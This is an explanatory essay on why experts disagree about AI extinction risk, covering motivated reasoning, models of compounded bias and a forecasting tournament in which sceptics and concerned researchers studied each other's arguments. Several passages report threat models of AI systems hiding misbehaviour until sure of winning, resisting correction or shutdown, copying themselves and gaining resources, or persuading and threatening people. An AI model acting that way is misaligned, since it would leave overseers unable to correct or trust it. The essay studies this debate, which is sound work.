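*AI as Normal Technology* puts AI's transformative effects decades away, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't count a breakthrough in capabilities against it, but events in the next few years still could. In the joint statement, they accept that their view has failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. They also think their framework might survive if strong AGI came by a more gradual route, and they define AGI partly by the environment in which a system works, so people could later disagree about whether a particular system qualified. *AI 2027* has the same problem with its dates. Its writers' medians for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario, and had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the joint statement.

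The objection Barnett and colleagues raise applies more strongly to their own view. They claim that people can make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. They cite OpenAI's models, which became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company found and patched problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect this, since they believe fixes work until an AI is strong enough to resist them and win. The record so far is therefore about equally likely under both views. It is also hard to see which incident would count against fixing problems as they arise, because any fault that people survive can be treated as one they noticed and corrected.

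Both accounts make predictions about the period in between. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stage in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They think people will notice problems during this stage and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that systems will behave well until they are sure of winning, which would make problems harder to see as systems grew stronger. If engineers repeatedly caught such AIs resisting correction and fixed them in ways that lasted in stronger successors, that would favour Barnett and colleagues. If the fixes kept failing in stronger models, or only led them to hide the behaviour, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares.

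## Do interests and group loyalty explain the asymmetry?

Different background beliefs can lead two people to opposite conclusions about the same incident. But many people in the AI debate think their opponents simply believe whatever makes them money, flatters them or helps them keep their friends.

### Building a case for what one wants to believe

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that aims at a desired conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can. They aren't lying, and they can't believe anything they like, but their wish affects which memories and rules of reasoning they look for. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different material to mind.

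In one experiment Kunda reviews, researchers led some people to believe that extraversion is beneficial and others that introversion is. Both extraverts and introverts described themselves as more extraverted if they had heard that extraversion was the better trait. But the extraverts rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whatever they had heard. In a related study, people led to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times when they had acted introverted.

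Vague questions leave more room for this. Kunda cites research in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on clearly defined ones. The tendency weakened when the researchers gave them a specific definition of the trait. In the AI debate, people can define many terms to suit themselves, including "general intelligence" and "control".

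Wishful thinking can also shift a person's answer more when a question depends on many weak considerations than when one strong piece of evidence can settle it. Suppose ten considerations favour a claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ten count against it, each with a ratio of 1/1.5. An undecided person who weighed all twenty would stay at 50%. Someone who wants the claim to be true remembers eight of the favourable ones and five of the others. The three extra ones multiply the odds by about 3.4 and raise this person's confidence to 77%, although every consideration is genuine and has its proper weight. If a test then gave a result that is 100 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, their confidence would drop to about 3%, and the selective memory would hardly matter.

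Because feedback is slow, such a test may not come for years. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd, who studied biases in intelligence analysis before he moved to AI alignment, draws on work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. They concluded that experts can trust their intuition if their field has stable regularities, plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but picking stocks and forecasting world politics far ahead do not. Herd puts broad questions about AI risk in the second group.

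Predictions about next year's benchmarks can be checked fairly soon, so motives should distort them less than they distort beliefs about whether people could control a superhuman AI. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* writers and Narayanan and Kapoor fits this, since they agreed about the next few years and disagreed about what comes later. But honest people with different priors would also disagree most about the questions with the least evidence, so this pattern doesn't show that motives cause the disagreement.

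### Motives that each side sees in the other

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares people in the AI industry to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He argues that people whose income, reputation and stock options depend on unrestricted AI development will find it hard to accept that their product may be dangerous. He also reports that he and a co-author wrote a paper about deliberately designing a malevolent AI, and that senior researchers contacted them because they were worried about its effect on funding for the field. He mentions self-worth as another motive, since people may not want to believe that a machine could surpass them.

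Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, described such a reluctance in himself in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within months he had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He wrote that researchers find it painful to think they may have contributed to something very destructive, and that they are drawn to reassuring arguments instead.

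The industry's financial interests don't all favour the sceptical side. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, who are faculty and students at Boston University, say people should discount predictions of imminent, world-changing AI from executives who stand to benefit if others believe them. An AI company can gain if people believe its systems will soon be very powerful, and also if they believe those systems need little regulation. It would then have an interest in agreeing with the concerned side about timing and with the sceptical side about danger.

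Kumar and colleagues focus mainly on critics of AI, especially academics, writers and artists. They argue that AI threatens these people's livelihoods and status, and that the resulting anxiety and anger lead them to accept weak arguments against it. They also argue that opposing AI signals solidarity and moral seriousness, and that anyone who disagrees with the group risks being attacked by many of its members.

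These critics are mostly different people from those who warn of human extinction. According to Kumar and colleagues, they argue that chatbots are unreliable, that data centres damage the environment, and that companies trained their models on stolen work. Kumar and colleagues count extinction among the concerns that deserve more attention. Someone who fears for their job may even become sceptical about AI's capabilities, because it is comforting to think that the machine can't do the work.

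People who warn of extinction may have motives of their own. Herd suggests attachment to a theory, membership of a group, or a view of themselves as farsighted enough to face the possibility of doom. Yampolskiy says in his acknowledgements that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished.

### How small biases could multiply

The experiments on biased assimilation found an effect too small to explain why a careful reader would see nothing of value in the other side's arguments. Herd answers that each experiment measures one stage of thinking, while a view about AI risk is the product of many stages that may all be biased in the same direction.

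1. **Framing.** A person chooses how to break the question down. Joe Carlsmith lists six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and arrives at about 5%. Nate Soares lists three conditions that must all hold for things to go well if advanced AI arrives soon, and puts the chance of disaster above 90%.
2. **Selection.** The person chooses what to read and which objections to think about. A meta-analysis found that the odds of choosing information favoured agreeable material by about 1.9 to 1.
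3. **Evaluation.** They rate agreeable evidence somewhat higher. Herd estimates the difference at 8% to 16% in many experiments.
4. **Memory.** They may recall agreeable arguments more easily, by around 10%, although some studies found no difference or the reverse.
5. **Other people.** They rely on writers and colleagues they respect, who have been through the same four stages.

Framing can greatly change the estimate of even someone with no opinion. If they gave every item a 50% chance, they would get a 1.6% chance of disaster from Carlsmith's list and 87.5% from Soares's. Herd says he can make the two approaches agree, but only if he deliberately tries.

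He then expresses each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds. The table gives his figures for a scientist who takes care to read both sides and for a typical participant in the experiments.

| Stage | Careful reader | Typical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selection | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Evaluation | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Memory | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The same four stages in trusted people, combined | 1.69 | 3.08 |
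| All stages multiplied | 2.86 | 9.01 |
| After allowing for biases that pull in different directions | 2.30 | 6.60 |
| Confidence in a claim that deserves 50% | 69% | 86% |

He gets 58% for someone who works very hard to counter their biases and 97% for a motivated person in an echo chamber. Two careful readers who lean opposite ways would judge the same evenly balanced claim 69% and 31% likely to be true, and each would think the other had misjudged it.

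Herd calls these figures little better than order-of-magnitude guesses. He found no usable measurements for framing, and he assumes that other people's biases are about as large as one's own. Converting the figures into odds is an even bigger problem. Suppose someone reads 19 arguments for a claim and 10 against, a ratio of 1.9. If each argument for the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and each argument against it has a ratio of 1/1.5, the nine extra arguments multiply the odds by about 38, but with ratios of 1.05 and 1/1.05 they multiply the odds by only about 1.6. A reader who corrects for the imbalance need not end up biased. Similarly, a fair reader with a strong prior will rate one side's arguments higher without moving further towards that side than they should.

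His general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Several modest biases in the same direction can produce a large one, and an experiment that tests each separately won't reveal the combined effect. But the model applies equally to the concerned and sceptical sides, so it gives both a reason to be less confident without suggesting that either is more biased.

### A polished case and a rough one

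A person can also end up with a one-sided set of arguments even when everyone has judged the arguments fairly. People who find the case for a view convincing have a reason to spend years improving it, while those who find it weak usually work on something else. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this concern in a 2023 essay about his unease with very high estimates of AI risk.

Suppose the quality of an argument is random, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. The best of three attempts will score 75 on average, and the best of nineteen will score 95. A newcomer who reads the best argument from each side will usually prefer the side that made nineteen attempts, even if the other side is right. The newcomer has judged both arguments fairly, but one is better because people worked harder on it.

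Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, gives a similar example from a courtroom. A wise juror knows that lawyers look for experts who help their side, so the juror may give those experts' testimony less weight, even if every one of them is honest and impartial.

A newcomer to a group that formed around AI risk will hear an argument for risk that members have tested against many objections, and a sceptical argument that few of them have tried to improve. In much of AI research the reverse was true, at least until recently. Bengio says he used to accept his field's common arguments for setting the danger aside: human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were far too incompetent to be a threat, and nobody could design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. A student who joined such a laboratory would have heard these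 arguments from people they admired, and might have known the argument for risk only from a summary.

Yampolskiy thinks some sceptics are unconvinced because they have met only the weaker arguments for risk. But a reader who learned the sceptical case from his survey would have the same problem. It covers dozens of objections, many in only a few lines, and he lists some by name alone, including "Emus" and "Comic Books", because he considers them too weak to describe.

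His main remedy is education, because he thinks intelligent people can hardly study the best writing on AI risk and remain unconvinced. He notes that a 2009 panel of AI researchers also recommended education, but wanted to teach the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Either programme might change many minds just by giving people more of one side's arguments.

Critics of present-day AI can also have a one-sided collection of arguments. Kumar and colleagues borrow the philosopher Dan Williams's phrase "a marketplace of rationalizations", in which writers earn attention by supplying reasons for what their readers already want to believe. Much of what these writers supply is accurate but incomplete. A reader with no stake may then accept the criticisms because everyone they respect does. Kumar and colleagues consider this natural and probably rational.

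Still, more polished arguments are sometimes evidence that a side is right. A community may have grown because its first arguments were good, and a true claim may be easier to defend than a false one. But a reader would need some idea of how much work went into each side's case before treating the better one as a sign of truth.

### What ties interests to views on AI?

If Tappin and colleagues are right, a good test has to give people a reason to want a conclusion but no reason to believe it. Herd describes two experiments that come close to doing this.

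In a 2026 study, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave participants a personality test and told them, falsely and at random, that they matched a particular national character. Participants then joined that country's team, such as team France. This invented loyalty had a small effect on their judgements that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over. Usually about 15% looked properly for evidence against the rule. When the rule implied that they might die early, or supported a negative stereotype about them, about 50% did. People were evidently capable of a better test and were more likely to use it when they wanted the rule to be false.

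Two experiments give evidence that motives can affect reasoning, but neither was about AI. For AI, the evidence is mostly people's accounts of their own motives and each other's. Bengio's is among the most useful because he describes his own, but his change of mind can be explained almost as well without them. He expected human-level AI to be far off until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4, and his career depended on AI throughout. Under Kunda's theory, the new systems would have made it too hard for him to build a reassuring case, but a person with no such motive could have changed their mind at the same time.

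Kumar and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about critics. They write that data centres had existed for decades, but environmental complaints surged only after people had become angry about AI for other reasons. That timing is consistent with critics looking for more arguments against AI, but also with people worrying about data centres because companies had announced plans to build many more of them. Kumar and colleagues themselves take the projected growth seriously.

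A survey showing that AI company employees worry less about AI than other people would not show that their jobs changed their views. People who already think AI is safe are more willing to work for such companies, and people who think it is dangerous are more likely to work on safety. A stronger test would be for a funder to choose at random among equally good applicants for AI safety grants, so that researchers could compare the later views of those who got grants and those who didn't. But the recipients would also spend more time reading about AI risk, so the comparison would mix the effect of the money with that of the arguments.

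Two observations count against a purely self-interested explanation. About half of the AI researchers Gates interviewed said that a conversation about the risks had a lasting effect on their beliefs, although many presumably had careers that depended on AI. Bengio reached a conclusion that pained him and called his life's work into question. Group loyalty is harder to assess. When concerned and sceptical forecasters studied each other's reasons, their peers' future views were an informative crux, but people might follow their peers out of loyalty or because those peers are well informed.

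### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Byrd points out in *The Bias Fallacy* that a biased person can be right, so it is a mistake to conclude that people are wrong because they are biased. Kumar and colleagues avoid this mistake by checking the critics' claims separately from their motives. For example, they estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does in a year. If that estimate is right, it rebuts the claim that individual users do great harm to the environment, and whether it is right doesn't depend on the critics' motives.

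Bias matters more when people have to take someone's word for something than when they can check it themselves. Ballantyne discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you think Kirsten clearly played better than Aksel at a school music contest, but the man beside you thinks the opposite. If you then learn that he is Aksel's father, you can reasonably give his opinion less weight. But if he points out that Kirsten skipped a page of the score, you can check that against the score, whatever his bias.

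Ballantyne adds that even the father's opinion might deserve respect if he were a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. To dismiss someone as biased, you need evidence that something tends to distort their judgement and no sign that anything corrects for it. People often reason instead that they are right, so their opponent is wrong, and that since the opponent is neither stupid nor ignorant, they must be biased. This reasoning would let anyone dismiss every critic, including those who know far more. It is also another way to count a prior twice, because the belief in dispute is what makes the opponent look biased.

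Even without that shortcut, motives are too easy to find. Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, observed in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that people can name biases on either side of any issue. Someone might support a colony on the moon because they grew up with science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike new technology. In the AI debate, critics can point to a company researcher's shares or a safety researcher's interest in promoting the field. If a critic can find a plausible motive for 95% of the people who are wrong and 95% of those who are right, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a convincing story about someone's motive is no evidence of whether they are right.

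People also disagree about which biases are serious. In one experiment Alexander describes, supporters of Israel and supporters of Palestine watched the same video, which was meant to be neutral, and each group thought it was biased towards the other. People in the AI debate may likewise notice the other side's financial interests and think their own are harmless. People with an interest in the outcome often have relevant knowledge too. Someone who works at an AI company may see systems that outsiders can't, and a translator may know better than an engineer what a machine translation gets wrong. Whether others treat such people as experts or as interested parties may depend on whether they agree with them.

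Alexander thinks it is fair to point out a bias when this gives people surprising information, when someone has measured the bias, or when a less biased source is available. For example, suppose independent testers pass 80% of safe AI systems and 20% of dangerous ones, while a developer testing its own systems passes 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the dangerous ones. An independent pass is 4 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one, so it would raise an undecided person's confidence that a system is safe from 50% to 80%. A pass from the developer is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe system, so it would raise that confidence to 60%. People who learn that the developer ran the test should therefore find a pass less reassuring, but it is still slight evidence that the system is safe.

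## What happened when the two sides studied each other's arguments?

People may also find the other side's arguments weak because they have never properly heard them. If that is the main reason, studying those arguments should move them towards the other side.

### How well AI researchers know the case for concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work on AI how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever else they are trying to do. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. For the alignment problem, a better-known idea, the figure was 33%. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't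 be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.)

The participants who worried least about AI also knew least about the safety ideas Field asked about. Not knowing these ideas may make people worry less, but concern could also come first, since people who find the danger plausible have a reason to read more about it and people who find it far-fetched tend to stop early. About one participant in eleven was an AI safety researcher, and Field recruited most of these from a single fellowship programme. Their job is to study these ideas, so they probably account for part of the link. Field also emailed 1,090 people and received only 111 answers, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

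Someone can know an argument without knowing what specialists call it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Since 63% hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14% must have accepted something close to the claim while hardly knowing the term. And 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so people who knew little of the vocabulary often still had some concern.

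The safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge. They were less familiar than their colleagues with some standard ideas in machine learning, particularly the more difficult ones. Each side could use Field's results to say that its critics haven't done the reading. To find out whether the reading would change anyone's mind, someone has to get both sides to do it.

### A tournament in 2022

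The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had the two sides study each other's arguments. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists worked with *superforecasters*, people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated how likely various disasters were, and had an incentive to share arguments that would persuade the others.

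*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but by a much smaller margin. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would soon be able to do.

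Readers of the results doubted that the tournament had been a fair test. Alexander pointed out that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and had only a couple of months to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant on the concerned side admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent advances were hype, so he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

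### Eight weeks of discussion

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a second study to address these criticisms and ran it in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, this time meant to find out why the participants disagreed. The journal Risk Analysis published a version in December 2025.

The organisers chose 11 sceptics who had given human extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected all of them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended some of them.

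The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people but allowed the survivors to rebuild would not count.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange turned combative. The sceptics also read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky that argues for taking advanced AI very seriously, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

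The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The study is therefore a better test of whether sceptics are unfamiliar with the case for concern than of whether concerned people are unfamiliar with the case against it.

| Probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
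|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the medians moved slightly closer together. The sceptics' mean, however, moved away from the concerned group's view. If evidence had caused the shifts in the medians, it would have been weak evidence, because the first shift multiplies the odds by 3/4 and the second by 1.2.

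Much of the change in the forecasts had little to do with the discussions. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave this new attention or the prospect of regulation as the reason. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six credited the discussions, after coming to think it more likely that an AI would take control without wiping people out. The project had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without talking to the other side, so nobody can say how far the medians would have moved anyway.

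Some sceptics changed their forecasts because of the project. One doubled a very low forecast after noticing that most people had given higher ones. Another started at one in a hundred million. On a call, this person guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years and that any change would almost certainly be upwards, then realised that this meant the forecast was already too low. This reasoning uses the rule about expected changes of mind that Dorst's work on polarisation starts from. The sceptic raised the forecast tenfold, and later raised it again.

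The project's participants hardly converged, even though they spent weeks in the kind of discussion where Mercier and Sperber expect reasoning to work best, with moderators to keep it civil. But nobody could check a forecast for 2100 as people could check answers to the logic problems in the experiments supporting Mercier and Sperber's theory.

### Could each side state the other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the participants still did not understand each other. At the end, everyone named the three best arguments on each side, and the researchers compared the arguments people named for the other side with those the other side named for itself.

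Each side's description of the other's arguments closely matched what the other side said. Sceptics said that a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, and that people would probably bring dangerous systems under control. Concerned participants attributed all four arguments to them. The sceptics knew that the concerned group saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem, expected instrumental convergence, and thought that competition would make developers careless.

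One sceptic, writing as a concerned participant might, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" and said that they had "provided no convincing argument" against instrumental convergence. This sceptic could reproduce the other side's irritation, and so knew how their own case sounded to people who didn't accept it.

Neither side's account of the other's case fully matched the original. The concerned group did not separately list the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. The sceptics left out the concerned group's claim that survival itself depends on many things going right, a claim that turned out to matter a great deal.

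Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptical group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Some participants said the other side was misunderstanding them. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement as moderate in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because the researchers judged the summaries themselves, and someone can list an argument's main points without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

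They also did not ask participants to score the quality of both sides' arguments, so the study does not directly measure whether people judged their own side's arguments more favorably. It does show that people can state the other side's main arguments accurately, after dozens of hours of work, and still be almost unmoved by them. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement among these 22 people, though it may explain why many casual followers of the debate dismiss one side.

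### Putting a number on a crux

Another possibility was that the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to name a *crux*, a question whose answer would change their view of the larger dispute. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants spent ten minutes forecasting and 4 that they spent about an hour on. All but one would have an answer by 2030.

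For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these two figures and the person's original forecast, the researchers calculated what the person should think if the event did not happen. They then scored the question by how much its answer would improve the person's forecast on average:

value of information = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast if no, forecast now)

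D measures the distance between a new forecast *q* and an old forecast *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The measure is zero when a person's forecast stays the same, and it grows with the size of the change. A question therefore scores well only if its answer has a reasonable chance of changing the forecast by a reasonable amount. The researchers divided each score by the highest one possible for that person, which is the score for learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A score of 100% means that the answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen, and 0% means that it would not change the person's forecast.

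The median score for each person's best question was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. Two hypothetical cruxes illustrate these scores, and the table converts both cruxes into likelihood ratios.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
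| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Likelihood ratio if it happens | about 1/5 | about 3.5 |
| Likelihood ratio if it doesn't | about 1.3 | about 0.4 |

Counting cases shows where the ratios come from. The concerned participant expects a catastrophe in 250 of 1,000 possible futures. They expect the event in 200, about 12 of which end in catastrophe. The event therefore happens in about 12 of the 250 catastrophic futures (5%) and about 188 of the 750 others (25%), so it is about a fifth as likely in a catastrophic future as in the others. For the sceptic, the event happens in about 67% of catastrophic futures and 20% of the others, a ratio of about 3.5.

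Both people would thus treat the event as fairly strong evidence. The scores are low because each thinks the event probably won't happen. The concerned participant sees an 80% chance that it won't, in which case their forecast rises only from 25% to about 30%.

### What each side would want to know

The two examples also show that the groups were waiting for different news, good for the concerned participant and bad for the sceptic. In the real study, too, the two groups' highest-scoring questions had little in common. Each pair of figures in the table gives the median probability of the event, then the median probability of catastrophe if it happens.

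| Event by 2030 | Concerned group (25% at the start) | Sceptical group (0.10% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, then 6% | 3%, then 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree that someone has solved alignment in principle | 5%, then 2% | 5%, then 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5%, then 40% | 2%, then 0.20% |
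| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30%, then 28% | 5%, then 1.0% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, then 25% | 1%, then 1.0% |

Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts at all if those researchers had changed their minds. One of the seven explained that alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so any update would depend on their reasons. The concerned group gave some weight to superforecasters changing their minds, but much less than to alignment researchers doing so.

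This could be group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers as a source of information. If people whose reasoning you trust have all become worried by 2030, something has probably happened that would worry you too. But if you think someone reasons poorly today, you learn little from their later change of mind. A low opinion of the other side's arguments can therefore sustain itself, because it also removes a reason to pay attention when the other side learns something.

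Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Whether AI helped the American economy grow by 4% a year, whether the government required testing before release, and whether AI risk became a party-political issue made no difference to the median person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either group. People who argue about these topics may be discussing something neither of them would count as evidence about catastrophe.

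Each group had only 11 people, so the ranking of many questions by score could easily be due to chance. Participants also gave inconsistent answers. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median answer was that this would raise the probability of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point. Participants were poor at predicting their own reactions, too. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because of increased attention from politicians.

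### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can matter to both sides even if its answer wouldn't bring their views closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore gave each question a second score, which compares how far apart two people are now with how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer.

In an example of an almost perfect shared crux, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only because Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they will agree by 2030 whether or not it happens.

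Nothing on the participants' list came close to this. The best shared crux was the question about AI copying itself, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. It would resolve as "yes" if METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found that the leading systems could do all three. The researchers calculated the result for every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, then picked the middle pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

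| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake puts the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%. Averaging their odds gives about 22%. Using this probability to weight the gaps that would follow a "yes" and a "no" gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues use instead, the gap shrinks by 5.35%.

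If testers do find the abilities, Blake and Yael will move further apart, because both will become more worried, Yael much more so. They can expect to converge only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael. A "no" would also reassure the median concerned participant, whose forecast would drop from 25% to about 23%.

Alarming evidence does little to close a gap like this because of how odds work. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% agree completely about how to read each new piece of evidence. Bringing the sceptic up to 50% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000. The same evidence would bring the concerned person to 99.7%, so the gap between them would grow from about 25 points to about 50. Reassuring evidence with a ratio of 1/33 would bring the concerned person down to 1% and the sceptic to 0.003%, leaving a gap of about one point.

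A consistent sceptic also can't expect to be alarmed. If someone at 0.1% thought there was a 10% chance of moving to 1% by 2030, that possibility alone would account for their whole 0.1%. The median sceptic would have become ten times as worried if testers found the three abilities, but gave this only a 1% chance. So a low score means that sceptics expect not to see such a finding, not that they would ignore it.

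The project may have missed better cruxes. Participants also answered each question separately, and several surprising events together could change their views much more than any single event. Even so, the results count against the idea that the two groups mainly disagreed about the next few years.

### Agreement about a longer future

The groups were much closer on some questions about the more distant future, including how likely powerful AI was. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental tasks in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

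They also expected AI to cause serious harm eventually. At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table shows when the median member of each group expected AI to cause at least one of these. Because each figure is a separate median, the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

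| Period | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

On the main question, the concerned group's final forecast was more than 150 times the sceptics'. On this broader question, it was less than five times as high for the period before 2100, and the two groups were only about ten percentage points apart over the whole thousand years. Part of the original gap therefore came from the strict definition of catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, who shared most of the concerned group's views, similarly found the focus on extinction potentially misleading, and thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome in general.

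The two sides still disagreed under the wider definition. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The two totals for the next thousand years may hide different expectations, since one person could be thinking mainly of extinction and another of widespread misery. But many sceptics did not consider themselves unconcerned. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

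The two sides differed most over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that even after AI could do most mental work, a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected AI's physical abilities to lag behind its mental ones, and thought cost or political decisions might keep powerful systems out of use. Concerned participants answered that human-level AI would rapidly speed up further research, and that a system without a body could still act through computers or by paying, persuading or threatening people.

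The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Sceptics thought an AI could have a huge range of goals, few of which would require it to get rid of people. One asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants thought an AI would not have to be hostile to get rid of people, because in pursuing almost any goal it might use up the resources people need to live or remove people as a possible threat.

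### How far to trust a long argument

Rosenberg and colleagues thought many of these exchanges reflected a more general disagreement about how to predict the future. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and rarely in the way theories predict. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

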